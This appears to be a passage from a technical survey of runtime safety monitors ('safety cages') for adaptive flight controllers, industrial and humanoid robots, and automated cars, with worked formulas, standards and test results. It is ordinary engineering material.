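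Larson and colleagues tested this by inserting a hardover at every half-second of a manoeuvre, so 20 seconds of flight required 40 simulations. They flew conditions that exceeded 80% of the design load only if further analysis showed that the scripted stick movements partly caused this and runs with recorded pilot inputs stayed within the limit. In a few of the most severe simulated failures, the limiter disengaged the network almost immediately or during the manoeuvre, even without a hardover. Using recorded pilot inputs also solved this problem, because the pilots compensated for the aircraft's poor stability. In flight, pilots had to avoid pulling the stick faster than the window could follow. Larson and colleagues do not report how many disengagements occurred in flight, and neither do Bosworth's or Burken's accounts of the results, so the rate of nuisance activations in flight is unknown.

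The limiter's narrow window suited an undamaged aircraft, but the network needed more room to compensate for damage. The engineers therefore widened the window when a failure began, by an amount that depended on the failure's type and size. They could do this because NASA had chosen and inserted the failure. After real damage, another system would first have to detect and identify the failure.

### When adaptation made the aircraft harder to fly

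Two test pilots flew in close formation with another aircraft, with the stabilator fixed at or near its normal position for level flight, called trim. They rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, from 1 (excellent) to 10 (uncontrollable). A rating of 7 means that the pilot can't do the task adequately with a tolerable workload. For precise tracking, the undamaged aircraft earned a 2 from both pilots, and Bosworth and Williams-Hayes report these ratings with simulated damage:

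| Stabilator position | Pilot | Without adaptation | With adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| At trim | A | 5, later 3 | 3 |
| At trim | B | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| −2° from trim | A | 3 | 2 |
| −2° from trim | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| −4° from trim | A | 3 | 3 |
| −4° from trim | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

The failure had less effect than the engineers expected, partly because the pilots also adapted. Pilot A's rating improved from 5 to 3 between two attempts without the network. While tracking, the pilot had unconsciously begun to move the stick diagonally, which offset some of the unwanted roll.

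Adaptation generally improved the pitch response. But in two of pilot B's tests, it led to a pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's corrections are out of phase with the aircraft's motion and keep the aircraft rolling from side to side. Pilot A flew the same simulated failures without this problem. The networks learned different weights in different flights, so one pilot's successful test did not show how the controller would behave with another pilot.

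Bosworth and Williams-Hayes put the recorded weights into a linear model to find the cause. One pitch weight had grown to 0.33, which reduced the unwanted pitching caused by roll commands but also distorted the roll response. A roll weight could have corrected this distortion by moving from −0.15 to its limit of −0.5, but a safeguard kept it at −0.15. The engineers had given the network dead zones, ranges of error too small to trigger learning, to stop it from reacting to trivial errors. They set these at 120% of the errors seen in simulated flight without damage. The roll errors during the oscillation were smaller than that, so they did not trigger learning.

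The limits on the weights also restricted the network's useful corrections. One pitch weight often reached its limit of 0.5 in magnitude. In the simplified example of the half-effective controls, a weight of 0.5 restores only 5 × 1.5 = 7.5 of the desired 10°/s². Bosworth and Williams-Hayes suggest that a higher limit might have improved pitch tracking, but it would also have given a faulty network more authority.

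### Better margins, restless weights

The network was more successful when NASA used the canards to make the aircraft less stable. Bosworth measured the gain margin, which here is how much the control loop could weaken before the aircraft became unstable. The table converts his decibel values to percentages. A canard setting of 1 means normal operation, and more negative settings mean less stability.

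| Canard setting | Tolerable loss without adaptation | With adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 46% | 52% |
| −1.0 | 30% | 53% |
| −1.25 | 25% | 41% |
| −1.5 | 18% | 44% |
| −1.75 | 7% | Not yet flown |

These measurements describe the network after one series of manoeuvres. When the pilot repeated the last manoeuvre at −1.5, moving the stick back and forth at increasing speed, the weights kept changing and one reached its limit. The aircraft followed commands more closely, but the control loop had also become stronger, which left less stability margin at high frequencies. Bosworth warned that further growth could eventually make the controls interact with vibrations of the airframe. The network did not measure this margin and would respond only after oscillations had begun.

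Burken and colleagues traced part of the weight growth to the choice of inputs. One input was the ordinary feedback correction, which the controller calculated from the same error that drove the learning. The correction and the error usually had the same sign, so the weight on that input tended to grow in one direction. The link between the processors also added a delay of 50 to 60 milliseconds, causing errors that no weight could remove. These errors led the network to increase its gain, which could cause oscillations and larger errors that raised the gain further. The engineers had introduced the weight limits and large dead zones to contain this growth.

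Their redesign removed that input, so it could use smaller dead zones. It also slowed learning during violent manoeuvres and made unneeded weights shrink over time. With the stabilator fixed at trim, the largest roll-rate error in a banking manoeuvre was 7°/s with the redesign and about 14°/s with either the first version or no adaptation. The average rating for precise formation flying was 4 without adaptation, 5 with the first version and 3 with the redesign. Burken and colleagues caution that a definitive result would need more ratings. The proof of bounded errors and weights covered both versions, even though the first was rated worse than no adaptation.

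### The Air Force studies

Test pilots and a control room supervised the F-15 flights, but the US Air Force also wanted advanced controllers in uncrewed aircraft. From 2008, John Schierman and colleagues at Barron Associates, a research company, studied run-time verification for adaptive flight control. *Safety Certification Challenges for Future Air Force Systems* describes the wider aim as a shift from offline assurance to technology that enforces safe operating limits during flight.

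Barron Associates' *Runtime Assurance for Complex Autonomy*, which reports on a three-year programme for the Air Force Research Laboratory, describes an approach that extended Simplex with multiple transition controllers and recovery actions. A single backup may be unable to take over in every state. For example, if an adaptive controller fails while the aircraft is rolling steeply, and the backup can recover only from gentler flight, a transition controller could level the wings before handing over to the backup. This would let the aircraft use more of its performance before the monitor had to intervene. But each additional controller needs its own verified region of recovery, and the monitor has to choose the right controller.

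Certification remained difficult. *Runtime Assurance for Complex Autonomy* attributes this to a lack of useful tools for analyzing software that is highly complex and may not behave the same way twice. Without a pilot, more software also falls under strict requirements. A poor route from a mission planner may be only an inconvenience if a pilot can reject it, but an unmanned aircraft might follow it into a hillside. Clark, Richards and colleagues (2020) presented a framework for unmanned systems in *Runtime Assurance for Autonomous Aerospace Systems*, and the run-time assurance standard from ASTM (2021) includes a neural-network adaptive flight controller among its examples.

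Barron Associates' design also included a separate function for detecting hardware faults. A monitor that only detects an aircraft's departures from its commands can't distinguish a controller failure from an aircraft failure, and switching controllers may help only with the first. On the F-15, the conventional control laws were a dependable backup because the damage was simulated in software and the airframe was intact. Those laws might not keep an aircraft with real damage flying, and disengaging the network could remove the only controller able to do so.

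## From the 1990s: fences, force limits and virtual cages around robots

A factory robot bolted to the floor only has to stop when its safety cage intervenes, whereas an aircraft whose cage disengages one controller needs another that can fly it. For decades, engineers therefore put factory robots behind a steel fence with a gate that cut power to the motors when opened. Ostermann, Huelke and Kahl (2011) explain in *Freed from fences* that industrial robots work behind rigid guards to lower the risk of people coming into contact with them.

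A fence protects people if they stay outside while the robot moves, and if the robot is harmless without power. The first condition fails whenever someone has to go in to install, program or repair the machine. In 2015 a robot at a Volkswagen factory in Baunatal, Germany, crushed a contractor who was helping set it up inside its cage. The second condition usually holds for a fixed arm, because brakes hold its joints in place when the power goes off.

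A fence should also not be relied on to stop the robot. *Robot safety*, a guide by the fence manufacturer Axelent, warns that a fast robot can deform even a strong fence, and recommends separate devices to limit how far the arm can go. Motor drives can now do this by monitoring the robot's movement. According to Assembly's *Robot Safety Comes of Age*, engineers traditionally guarded the whole area the robot could reach, but with such drives they can limit the guarding to the area where it is programmed to go.

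### A boundary inside the knee

Surgeons work with their hands next to the robot's tool, so they can't stand behind a fence. In the 1990s, Brian Davies and colleagues at Imperial College London developed "active constraints" for a knee-surgery robot, later named Acrobot. Before the operation, the surgeon marks on a scan which bone to remove. During the operation, the surgeon pushes a handle beside the cutter, and the robot's response depends on where the cutter is.

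1. Well inside the planned region, the motors let the cutter move freely.
2. Near the boundary, they resist more strongly the closer the cutter gets.
3. At the boundary, they push back hard enough to stop it.

The surgeon is the primary controller, as the pilot is in an Airbus. The boundary is a hard limit, but the surgeon feels growing resistance as a warning before the cutter reaches it. The boundary also gives way slightly, so the planned boundary needs a margin. If the motors push back with 50 newtons for every millimetre of overshoot, a surgeon pressing with 50 newtons moves the cutter one millimetre too far.

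Justin Cobb and colleagues published a randomised trial of the Acrobot in 2006. Surgeons aligned the knee within two degrees of the plan in all 13 operations with the robot, and in 6 of 15 without it. If the robot made no difference, the chance of all nine misses falling in the conventional group would be less than one in a thousand. But the trial measured accuracy, and was far too small to show whether the robot's constraint prevents rare injuries.

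The robot also needs the bone's position. Surgeons clamp the leg and touch reference points on the bone to match the bone with the scan. If the bone then shifts three millimetres unnoticed, the robot enforces a boundary that is three millimetres out of place.

Factory workers move, so a boundary that protects them has to move too. In *Active Safety Control for Dynamic Human-Robot Interaction*, Kimmel and Hirche keep a robot inside a permitted region that changes as the person moves. Their method relies on invariance, like the safe set of the braking vehicle. Invariance is harder to guarantee with a moving boundary, because the region can shrink faster than a heavy arm can retreat. The controller therefore has to account for the boundary's motion as well as the robot's.

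### How far away is far enough?

The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. A supplement from 2016, ISO/TS 15066, sets out how people and robots can share a space without a fence. One method is speed and separation monitoring, in which sensors track people and the robot slows or stops before anyone can reach it while it is moving. The minimum distance is

S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + C + Z.

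Here v_h is the person's speed towards the robot and v_r is the robot's speed towards the person. T_r is the time the system takes to react, and T_s is the time the robot then takes to stop, during which it travels the braking distance B. C allows for a body part that is closer than the sensor can tell, such as an outstretched arm when a floor-level scanner detects only the legs. Z covers errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

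Suppose the system reacts in 0.1 s, the robot brakes at a constant 3.33 m/s², C is 1 m and Z is 0.06 m. Walking speed is usually assumed to be 1.6 m/s.

| Part of the distance | Robot at 1 m/s | Robot at 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| The person's movement | 0.64 m | 0.40 m |
| The robot's movement before braking | 0.10 m | 0.05 m |
| The robot's movement while braking | 0.15 m | 0.04 m |
| Allowance for reach | 1.00 m | 1.00 m |
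| Measurement errors | 0.06 m | 0.06 m |
| Total | 1.95 m | 1.55 m |

Halving the robot's speed shortens the required distance by only 40 cm, because more than half of that distance is an allowance for what the scanner can't detect. A better sensor would save more space than a slower robot. The calculated distance is too short if someone runs. At 3 m/s, a person covers 1.2 m before the faster robot stops, and the required distance grows to 2.51 m.

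### Limits on contact

A robot that stops whenever someone comes within two metres can't hand that person a part. Power and force limiting, the alternative in ISO/TS 15066, allows contact but keeps it gentle. The supplement lists maximum forces and pressures for 29 places on the body, based on experiments at the University of Mainz in which 100 volunteers reported when pressure became painful.

To turn a force into a speed limit, the supplement treats the body as a spring of stiffness k. In a collision between a robot of effective mass m_R and a body part of mass m_H, the energy that goes into the spring is ½μv², where v is the closing speed and

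1/μ = 1/m_H + 1/m_R.

A spring that pushes back with force F stores F²/(2k). Setting the two energies equal gives the highest permissible speed,

v = F/√(μk).

The supplement allows 140 newtons of lasting force on either the chest or the hand, and twice as much in a brief impact. It assumes the chest has a mass of 40 kg and a stiffness of 25 N/mm, so a robot with an effective mass of 15 kg may hit it at up to 0.54 m/s. The hand is stiffer, at 75 N/mm, but it weighs only 0.6 kg and is knocked out of the way, so the same robot may hit it at up to 1.35 m/s.

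If the hand is resting on a table, it can't move away. The same formula then uses the full 15 kg and the 140-newton limit for lasting contact, which gives a safe speed of 0.13 m/s, a tenth of the speed for a free hand. The robot may have no sensor to detect the table, so engineers have to examine the whole workplace for spots where the arm could trap someone.

### From injury to a speed limit

Pain is a cautious limit because contact usually hurts before it injures. In *On making robots understand safety*, Haddadin and colleagues (2012) started from injury instead. Car makers' crash-test measures were little help because they describe severe injuries, such as fractured skulls, while a robot arm moving at moderate speed is more likely to bruise or cut.

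The researchers dropped weights onto samples of pig abdominal tissue, varying the mass, impact speed and tip shape, including rounded tips of different sizes and a wedge. They then graded the damage on a medical scale, from intact skin through bruising to more serious wounds. For each shape, the results form a map of mass against speed, where a curve separates the impacts that cause a chosen grade of injury from those that don't. Heavier or sharper weights have to move more slowly to stay below the curve.

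A robot arm has no single mass to look up on this map. What matters is its reflected mass, which is how heavy the arm feels to someone it hits at a particular point and in a particular direction. For a direction u, the reflected mass m follows from

1/m = uᵀ J M⁻¹ Jᵀ u,

where the matrix M describes the inertia of the arm in its current posture, and J converts the speeds of the joints into the speed of the chosen point. An arm with one joint shows the effect. If it is a uniform rod, 1 m long and weighing 12 kg, the formula gives 4 kg at the tip and 16 kg halfway along.

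The motion supervisor that Haddadin and colleagues propose uses the map as a state-dependent clamp. In every control cycle it does the following:

1. It takes a list of points on the robot that might hit someone, each with its shape.
2. For each point, it calculates the direction of motion and the reflected mass.
3. It reads the highest safe speed for that mass and shape from the injury curve.
4. If any point would move faster than its limit, it slows the whole motion until all the points comply.

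Suppose an injury curve allows 1.5 m/s at the tip of a rod, where the effective mass is 4 kg, and 0.7 m/s at the middle, where it is 16 kg. If the controller commands the rod to turn at 1.6 radians per second, the tip would move at 1.6 m/s and the middle at 0.8 m/s, both too fast. A speed limit for the tip alone would allow 1.5 radians per second, but the supervisor has to slow the rod to 1.4 to keep the middle within its limit.

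The supervisor needs no explanation of the controller's motions, but it does need an accurate list of shapes. If the gripper picks up a screwdriver and nobody updates the list, the supervisor applies the curve for a blunt gripper to a sharp point. The experiments also have limits. Pig abdomen is a reasonable stand-in for human soft tissue, but tests on it reveal little about eye injuries, and a falling weight imitates a blow better than the sustained pressure of an arm pinning someone against a wall.

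### Deriving the rules of a monitor

A mobile robot that makes its own plans has hazards other than collisions. A planetary rover might drive while its camera is taking a picture, or extend its arm while crossing rough ground. In the early 2000s, Frédéric Py and Félix Ingrand, at the LAAS laboratory in Toulouse, built a request checker that sat between such a robot's mission-planning software and the modules that operated its hardware. When the planner requested an action, the checker compared it with everything the robot was already doing. If the combination broke a rule, the checker refused the request or stopped one of the activities under way.

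The checker worked much like the safety bag in ELEKTRA, and its designers still had to think of every rule themselves. A later group at LAAS, including Mathilde Machin, Jérémie Guiochet and Hélène Waeselynck, developed a framework called SMOF that derives the rules from a hazard analysis. The analysts go through each step of the robot's task and ask what would happen if it came too early, too late, too fast or not at all. They might find that a wheeled platform with an arm tips over if it drives fast with the arm extended. The condition to maintain is then that the platform never exceeds 1 m/s with the arm extended.

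The monitor has to act before the platform reaches 1 m/s. If the platform can gain 0.2 m/s before the brakes take hold, the monitor needs a margin from 0.8 to 1 m/s. This gives three speed ranges, which combine with the two arm positions to make six states.

| Speed | Arm folded | Arm extended |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 m/s | No action | No action |
| 0.8 to 1 m/s | Lock the arm | Brake |
| Above 1 m/s | Lock the arm | Forbidden |

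The monitor can brake or lock the folded arm. A model checker, a program that explores every sequence of states, searches for a combination of these interventions that makes the forbidden state unreachable. The checker must allow for speed and arm position changing in the same step, so the monitor must already act in the middle row when the arm is folded.

Braking in that state would also prevent the accident, but the platform could then never exceed 1 m/s, even with its arm folded. SMOF rejects this solution because the robot must still be able to reach every state that isn't dangerous. This requirement formally rules out a robot that is safe only because it never moves. The proof assumes that the brakes and the lock work, and it covers only the hazards that the analysts found.

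Hoang-Nam Chu, a doctoral student at LAAS, tested whether this kind of protection works in running software by injecting faults into the control software of a simulated robot. He automatically altered a valid sequence of requests to produce many faulty sequences, in which requests came at the wrong moment. Some of these requests should have been blocked and others were harmless, so the tests could reveal both missed detections and nuisance activations. A real planner's bugs may produce different faults, so the results don't give a failure rate in service.

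### A cage made of light

The term "safety cage" appears in a patent that Google applied for in 2014. Kuffner and Anderson-Sprecher (2016), in *Virtual Safety Cages for Robotic Devices*, call the enclosed space around a conventional robot a "static safety cage" and propose a four-step method for creating a virtual one that changes with the robot's task.

1. The robot receives an instruction, for example to move a box.
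2. A computer estimates the paths its parts may follow, using properties such as their momentum and the maximum torque of the joints.
3. From these paths, the computer works out the space that the robot and the box are likely to occupy.
4. A projector displays that space to people nearby, as a lit area on the floor or a hologram.

A patent's legal scope depends on its claims. All three independent claims end with a projector showing where the robot is expected to move, and none requires the robot to slow down or stop. Some dependent claims make the virtual cage shrink or grow when sensors detect a moving person, but they require only the displayed space to change. The patent therefore claims a system that warns people but doesn't change the robot's commands, so it lacks the intervention that defines a safety cage.

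The patent's description goes further than its claims. If a person's predicted path crosses the robot's, the computer may slow, redirect or stop the robot. For emergency stops, Kuffner and Anderson-Sprecher suggest assuming that people move at up to 3 m/s while the computer calculates and the robot stops. If calculating takes 0.1 seconds and stopping takes 0.4, a person can cover 1.5 m. Anderson-Sprecher's 2011 master's thesis, *Intelligent Monitoring of Assembly Operations*, had already dealt with safety zones and the timing of safety stops.

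The projection is a reliable warning only if the arm's path is predicted correctly. In one of the patent's examples, a worn or faulty part gives the arm a 96% chance of following one path and a 4% chance of following a longer one. A projector that showed only the likelier path would be wrong about once in 25 movements. Operators can enlarge the displayed space to include unlikely paths, but people may ignore a warning that covers too much of the floor. A controller that departs from its instruction could also send the arm outside the lit area. The patent reports no tests of how often these problems would occur.

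Fraunhofer IFF's *Planning Algorithm for Dynamically Establishing Safeguarded Areas* describes a system that also projects zones, which it calculates from the robot's position and planned path. Cameras monitor the zones for intruders, so a person who ignores or doesn't understand the light can still trigger a response.

### Robots that fall when the power goes off

ISO revised ISO 10218 in 2025 and incorporated the substance of ISO/TS 15066 into it. The revised standard replaces the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application", because even a low-force arm is dangerous when its gripper holds a knife.

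The revision was still meant for machines that can stop safely. According to BSI, the British standards body, in its published proposal for a separate standard on self-balancing robots, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of moving around. An IEEE (2025) study group on humanoids found that most robot standards assume a fixed machine, or one that stays upright without effort. A legged robot stays upright only while its motors keep correcting its balance. In Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*, a safety engineer said of cutting the power, "If you do that with a humanoid, it can fall over and crush you."

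Digit 5, a humanoid that the American company Agility Robotics unveiled in September 2026, weighs 129 kg and is 1.81 m tall, according to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*. If it toppled like a rigid rod pivoting about its foot, the top of its head would hit the ground at √(3gL), where g is the acceleration due to gravity and L is the robot's height. This is 7.3 m/s, more than thirteen times the speed at which the robot arm in the earlier example may touch a person's chest. A real robot would buckle and fall differently, but an emergency stop that drops it next to a person is clearly unsafe.

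Manufacturers therefore give their robots other ways to stop. When someone comes too close to Digit 5, a separate safety controller makes it stop or sit down. Agility's chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, describes a range of responses that depend on the person's position, instead of a simple off switch (TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*). The German company Neura Robotics says its 80 kg humanoid first tries to recover its balance after a fault and, if it can't, collapses onto itself.

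The protective distance has to allow for the time the robot takes to sit down. If that takes two seconds, a person walking toward it at 1.6 m/s covers 3.2 m in the meantime. The robot could hit someone within 1.8 m if it fell, so it has to start sitting down when the person is still 5 m away. In a busy warehouse aisle, it might therefore spend much of the day sitting.

A more basic problem is that sitting down requires working motors, joint sensors and balance control. An arm's brakes work when everything else has failed, but a humanoid's backup manoeuvre depends on much of the equipment whose failure it is supposed to handle. If the balance controller is a neural network, the cage relies on the kind of component it was meant to supervise. Neura's controlled collapse is less demanding, but it still has to work even if a knee joint has failed. Neither company has published failure rates for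 these manoeuvres.

The safety controller also needs a lot of information about its surroundings. Amit Goel of Nvidia, which supplies the computer for Digit 5, told Mint that the safety system and the main system need to communicate often and in detail. Ammann's traffic-light kernel lost some independence for the same reason.

An ISO committee is writing the missing standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced. Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) says the work began in July 2025. By June 2026, ISO was consulting on a committee draft. A vote among 89 member countries comes later, and the committee expects to publish by mid-2028. Agility plans to make Digit 5 generally available by the end of 2027, so the first customers may have to judge its safety without the standard.

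A Chinese draft plan from August 2026 calls for at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by 2028* (2026). Zhou and Zhang (2026), also of Xinhua, report that the industry ministry announced a consultation in December on plans for mandatory standards, including one each for mechanical and electrical safety.

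The ISO draft applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and it leaves out robots that an operator steers. In the summer of 2026, Mint described two recent mishaps in places the new standard would not cover. One humanoid danced out of control in a restaurant, and another kicked a small child during a performance.

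## From 2011: safety cages in road vehicles

A car is easier to make safe than a humanoid robot. If the engine loses power, the car coasts while the driver steers and brakes. German carmakers relied on this when they replaced the cable between the accelerator pedal and the engine with a computer. They agreed on E-Gas, a common way to monitor that computer. Texas Instruments (2023) attributes E-Gas to a working group of the VDA, the German carmakers' association.

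### Three levels around a throttle

The danger with an electronic throttle is that the engine delivers more power than the driver asked for. E-Gas divides the work of preventing this into three levels, which nvdungx, in *EGAS Architecture Concept*, an engineer's blog post, calls the functional, function monitoring and controller monitoring levels. In an engine they work like this:

1. The functional level reads the pedal and other sensors, calculates the torque the engine should produce, and sets the throttle accordingly.
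2. The function monitoring level uses a simpler calculation to find the highest torque that the pedal position could justify. It compares this with an estimate of the torque the engine is producing, and cuts the engine's power if the excess lasts too long.
3. The controller monitoring level tests the processor. A separate chip sends it questions with known answers, and shuts off the throttle's drive if an answer is wrong or late.

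The function monitoring level is a small safety cage, but it usually runs on the same processor as the program it checks, so a stuck bit like the one in Rushby's weapons example could make every torque comparison succeed. The separate chip's questions are meant to expose such a fault.

The monitor also has to tolerate brief errors, or it would keep cutting the power in response to noisy signals. *Sensor-Level Fault Diagnosis for Automotive Software Validation Using Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example requirement that, when pedal or throttle signals are implausible, the controller must limit torque to what the last plausible pedal position justifies, and engine speed may exceed the demanded value by more than 10% for at most 500 milliseconds. If a fault makes a car accelerate at 3 m/s² more than the driver wants, the car gains an extra 1.5 m/s (about 5 km/h) in that time, which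 most drivers could correct.

According to nvdungx, the E-Gas guidelines permit stopping the engine only when no other controllable reaction is available. They also require a test of the shut-off paths in every driving cycle. Without such a test, a cage that rarely intervenes could be broken for years before anyone noticed.

*Functional Safety for Hybrid and Electric Vehicles* (2012) describes torque monitoring as well established in combustion engines and presents a version for electric cars. Steering is harder, because an automated car can't just switch off its steering motor in a bend. *Autonomous vehicles can rely on these chassis functions* (2021), from the German engineering company IAV, describes an adapted three-level concept for automated steering. If a steering sensor fails, the car switches to a second sensor that uses a different technology, so the same fault is unlikely to affect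 both.

### Putting the safety requirement on the cage

The car industry received its own functional safety standard, ISO 26262, in November 2011 (Beckers, Côté et al., 2016). It grades hazards by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises, and how well the driver can control it. These ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest. Software outside these levels is called QM, for "quality management", and ZVEI's *Best Practice Guideline* says that engineers must not use it for safety functions.

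Driver-assistance systems fitted this scheme badly. A system that keeps its distance from the car ahead can brake and accelerate by itself, and its behaviour depends on complicated software that interprets sensor data. In *Safe automotive software*, Heckemann, Gesell and colleagues (2011) warned that certifying such systems "can be very complex or even impossible". They proposed surrounding the software with adaptive safety cages, whose limits change with the situation.

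Heckemann and colleagues' architecture combines data from several sensors to perceive the surroundings, and engineers can formally verify the cage. The safety requirements on the vehicle control software are then lower. Heckemann and colleagues cited Sha's 2001 article on Simplex, which had made a similar argument for control software in general.

ISO 26262 allows this through a method called decomposition. Engineers may split an ASIL D requirement between two components, for example by developing one to ASIL D and the other only as QM software. A neural network could be the QM component and the cage the ASIL D component. However, the two must be sufficiently independent, and a cage that gets its measurements from the same radar as the network may not be independent enough.

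*Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2016) recommended a similar split between an "actuator" and a monitor. The actuator is the machine-learning software that drives the car. It usually works but may sometimes be unsafe. If the monitor catches the actuator's dangerous commands, its remaining faults make the car drive badly without endangering anyone. Koopman and Wagner thought the complex driving algorithms would remain difficult to certify, but that this structure would let engineers use existing software safety methods. Their slides show an unmanned military vehicle that already had a safety monitor in 2009 (Koopman and Wagner).

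These proposals left open what the monitor should forbid. Adler, Feth and Schneider (2016), in *Safety Engineering for Autonomous Vehicles*, based their cages on five constraints. According to Kuutti and colleagues, they were meant to meet the standard's five levels, counting QM as one. One constraint that Kuutti and colleagues quote forbids "accelerating if a slower vehicle is closely in front", which still requires a programmer to put a number on "closely".

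### A following distance with a proof

In 2017 researchers at Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance technology, proposed such numbers in a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). As *Critical concrete scenario generation using scenario-based falsification* (2022) explains, RSS aims to guarantee that a car does not cause an accident. The car may still be in one, for instance if another driver hits it from behind.

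*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) uses the worst case to explain the rule for two cars in the same lane. The front car, at speed v_f, suddenly brakes as hard as it can, at b_max. The rear car, at speed v_r, takes a response time ρ to react. During that time it may do anything, and at worst it accelerates at its maximum rate, a_max. It then brakes at b_min or harder.

The front car stops after v_f²/(2b_max). The rear car covers v_rρ + ½a_maxρ² during the response time and reaches a speed of v_r + a_maxρ, from which it has to brake to a standstill. To stop without hitting the front car, it needs a gap of at least

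d = v_rρ + ½a_maxρ² + (v_r + a_maxρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max),

or zero if the result is negative.

This has the structure of a Simplex monitor. Any primary controller may drive as long as the gap is at least d, and braking is the backup. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verified the rule for cars travelling in the same direction, along with a version for cars approaching each other, in which both cars share the responsibility for stopping.

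The main criticism of RSS concerns its parameters. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) notes that the minimum distance follows from simple kinematics if the response time, acceleration and braking of the cars are known. But a car can't measure how hard the car in front can brake, and its own braking depends on tyres, load and road surface. The table shows how much these values matter when both cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and a_max is 2 m/s².

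| Response time | Rear car brakes at least at | Front car brakes at most at | Required gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 103 m |
| 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 79 m |
| 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 39 m |
| 0.5 s | 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 19 m |

On a busy motorway, other drivers would keep moving into a gap of 79 m, and the car would have to slow down each time to restore it. A car that keeps only 19 m fits into traffic, but the proof no longer covers it if its tyres deliver 6 m/s² instead of 8. The formula is equally correct in every row, so a carmaker or a regulator can't use it to decide which row to choose.

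The response time also depends on where the driving software runs. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies the rules to driving functions computed outside the car. If the communication link added 0.1 seconds to the 0.5-second response time, the gap in the second row would grow by almost 5 m.

### Two networks and one brake pedal

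In 2019 Kuutti and colleagues, at the University of Surrey and Jaguar Land Rover, tested a simpler cage on the two car-following networks described earlier. They cited precedents from robotics and aerospace, including Haddadin's work on injury and robot speed.

Their cage uses two measurements. Time headway is the distance to the car ahead divided by the car's own speed. Time to collision is the same distance divided by the closing speed. If two cars drive at 30 m/s, 10 m apart, the time to collision is infinite because the gap isn't shrinking, but the headway is a third of a second. Measuring headway therefore lets the cage detect a car that follows too closely at a constant distance.

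Each measurement leads to a minimum brake command, and the cage uses the stronger one. Kuutti, Bowden and Fallah (2021), in *Weakly Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Highway Driving via Virtual Safety Cages*, give the values:

| Time headway | Minimum braking | Time to collision | Minimum braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1.6 s | None | Above 2.5 s | None |
| 1.6 to 1.0 s | Rises from 20% to 50% | 2.5 to 1.5 s | Rises from 0 to 50% |
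| 1.0 to 0.5 s | Rises from 50% to 100% | 1.5 to 1.0 s | Rises from 50% to 100% |
| 0.5 s or less | 100% | 1.0 s or less | 100% |

The network's output y_nn runs from −1, full braking, to 1, full acceleration. If y_sc is the cage's minimum braking on the same scale, the car receives

y = min(y_nn, y_sc).

Above both thresholds, the cage sets no limit. Suppose the car is travelling at 30 m/s, 24 m behind another car travelling at 20 m/s. The headway is 0.8 s, which requires at least 70% braking, and the time to collision is 2.4 s, which requires at least 5%. If the network outputs 0.3, a moderate acceleration, the cage replaces it with −0.7. If the network brakes at 90%, the cage changes nothing.

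An ordinary emergency brake acts later than the Surrey cage. The one that *Advanced Longitudinal Control and Collision Avoidance for High-Risk Edge Cases* (2025) uses for comparison engages when the time to collision falls below 1.4 s. By then, the Surrey cage already requires 60% braking.

The networks had learned from two hours of simulated driving, in which a rule-based driver aimed for a headway of 2 s on dry roads. In the training data, the car ahead never braked harder than 2 m/s². In the tests, it braked at 3 to 6 m/s² about once an hour, on roads with friction between 0.4 and 1.0 times the dry value. Kuutti and colleagues ran each setup for ten simulated hours.

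| Setup | Collisions | Interventions | Smallest gap | Shortest headway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large network with cage | 0 | 0 | 23.8 m | 1.74 s |
| Small network without cage | 6 | – | 0 m | 0 s |
| Small network with cage | 0 | 360 | 7.3 m | 0.78 s |
| Small network, retrained, with cage | 0 | 198 | 13.1 m | 1.15 s |

Each intervention changed a single command, and the 360 together lasted 14.4 seconds, or 0.04% of the ten hours. If the cage had made no difference, the chance of all six crashes happening in the run without it would be one in 64, so the cage very probably prevented crashes.

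The test was much too short to show how reliable the cage is. After ten hours without a crash, Ladkin and Littlewood's rule gives 95% confidence only that the crash rate is at most one every 3.3 hours. That bound is weak even for traffic with an emergency stop every hour.

The run with the large network is even weaker evidence of how well the cage protects. This network never came closer than 23.8 m and never closed in faster than 8.9 m/s, so the time to collision never fell below 2.7 s. The headway also stayed above its threshold. The cage therefore had no reason to intervene, whatever the network commanded. It did, however, cause no nuisance activations in ten hours with a competent driver.

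### Where the thresholds fail

Kuutti and colleagues tuned the thresholds to avoid collisions and limit unnecessary interventions. That tuning partly explains the absence of collisions, and other kinds of traffic may need different values. The RSS distance follows from the physics of braking, whereas these thresholds don't describe a safe set.

Suppose the car approaches a stationary car at 30 m/s on a road with a friction coefficient of 0.4, the lowest value in the tests. It can brake at no more than about 3.9 m/s², so it needs 115 m to stop. The cage requires no braking until the time to collision falls to 2.5 s, when the stationary car is 75 m away. Unless the network brakes earlier, the cage intervenes too late to prevent a crash. The tests didn't reveal this because they consisted of following a car in traffic. The cage also monitors only one lane and can't steer.

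The simulator supplied the cage with exact measurements of headway and closing speed, and the network received the same measurements as inputs. On a real road, one faulty radar could therefore give both wrong values. Kuutti and colleagues list faulty measurements as a topic for further work.

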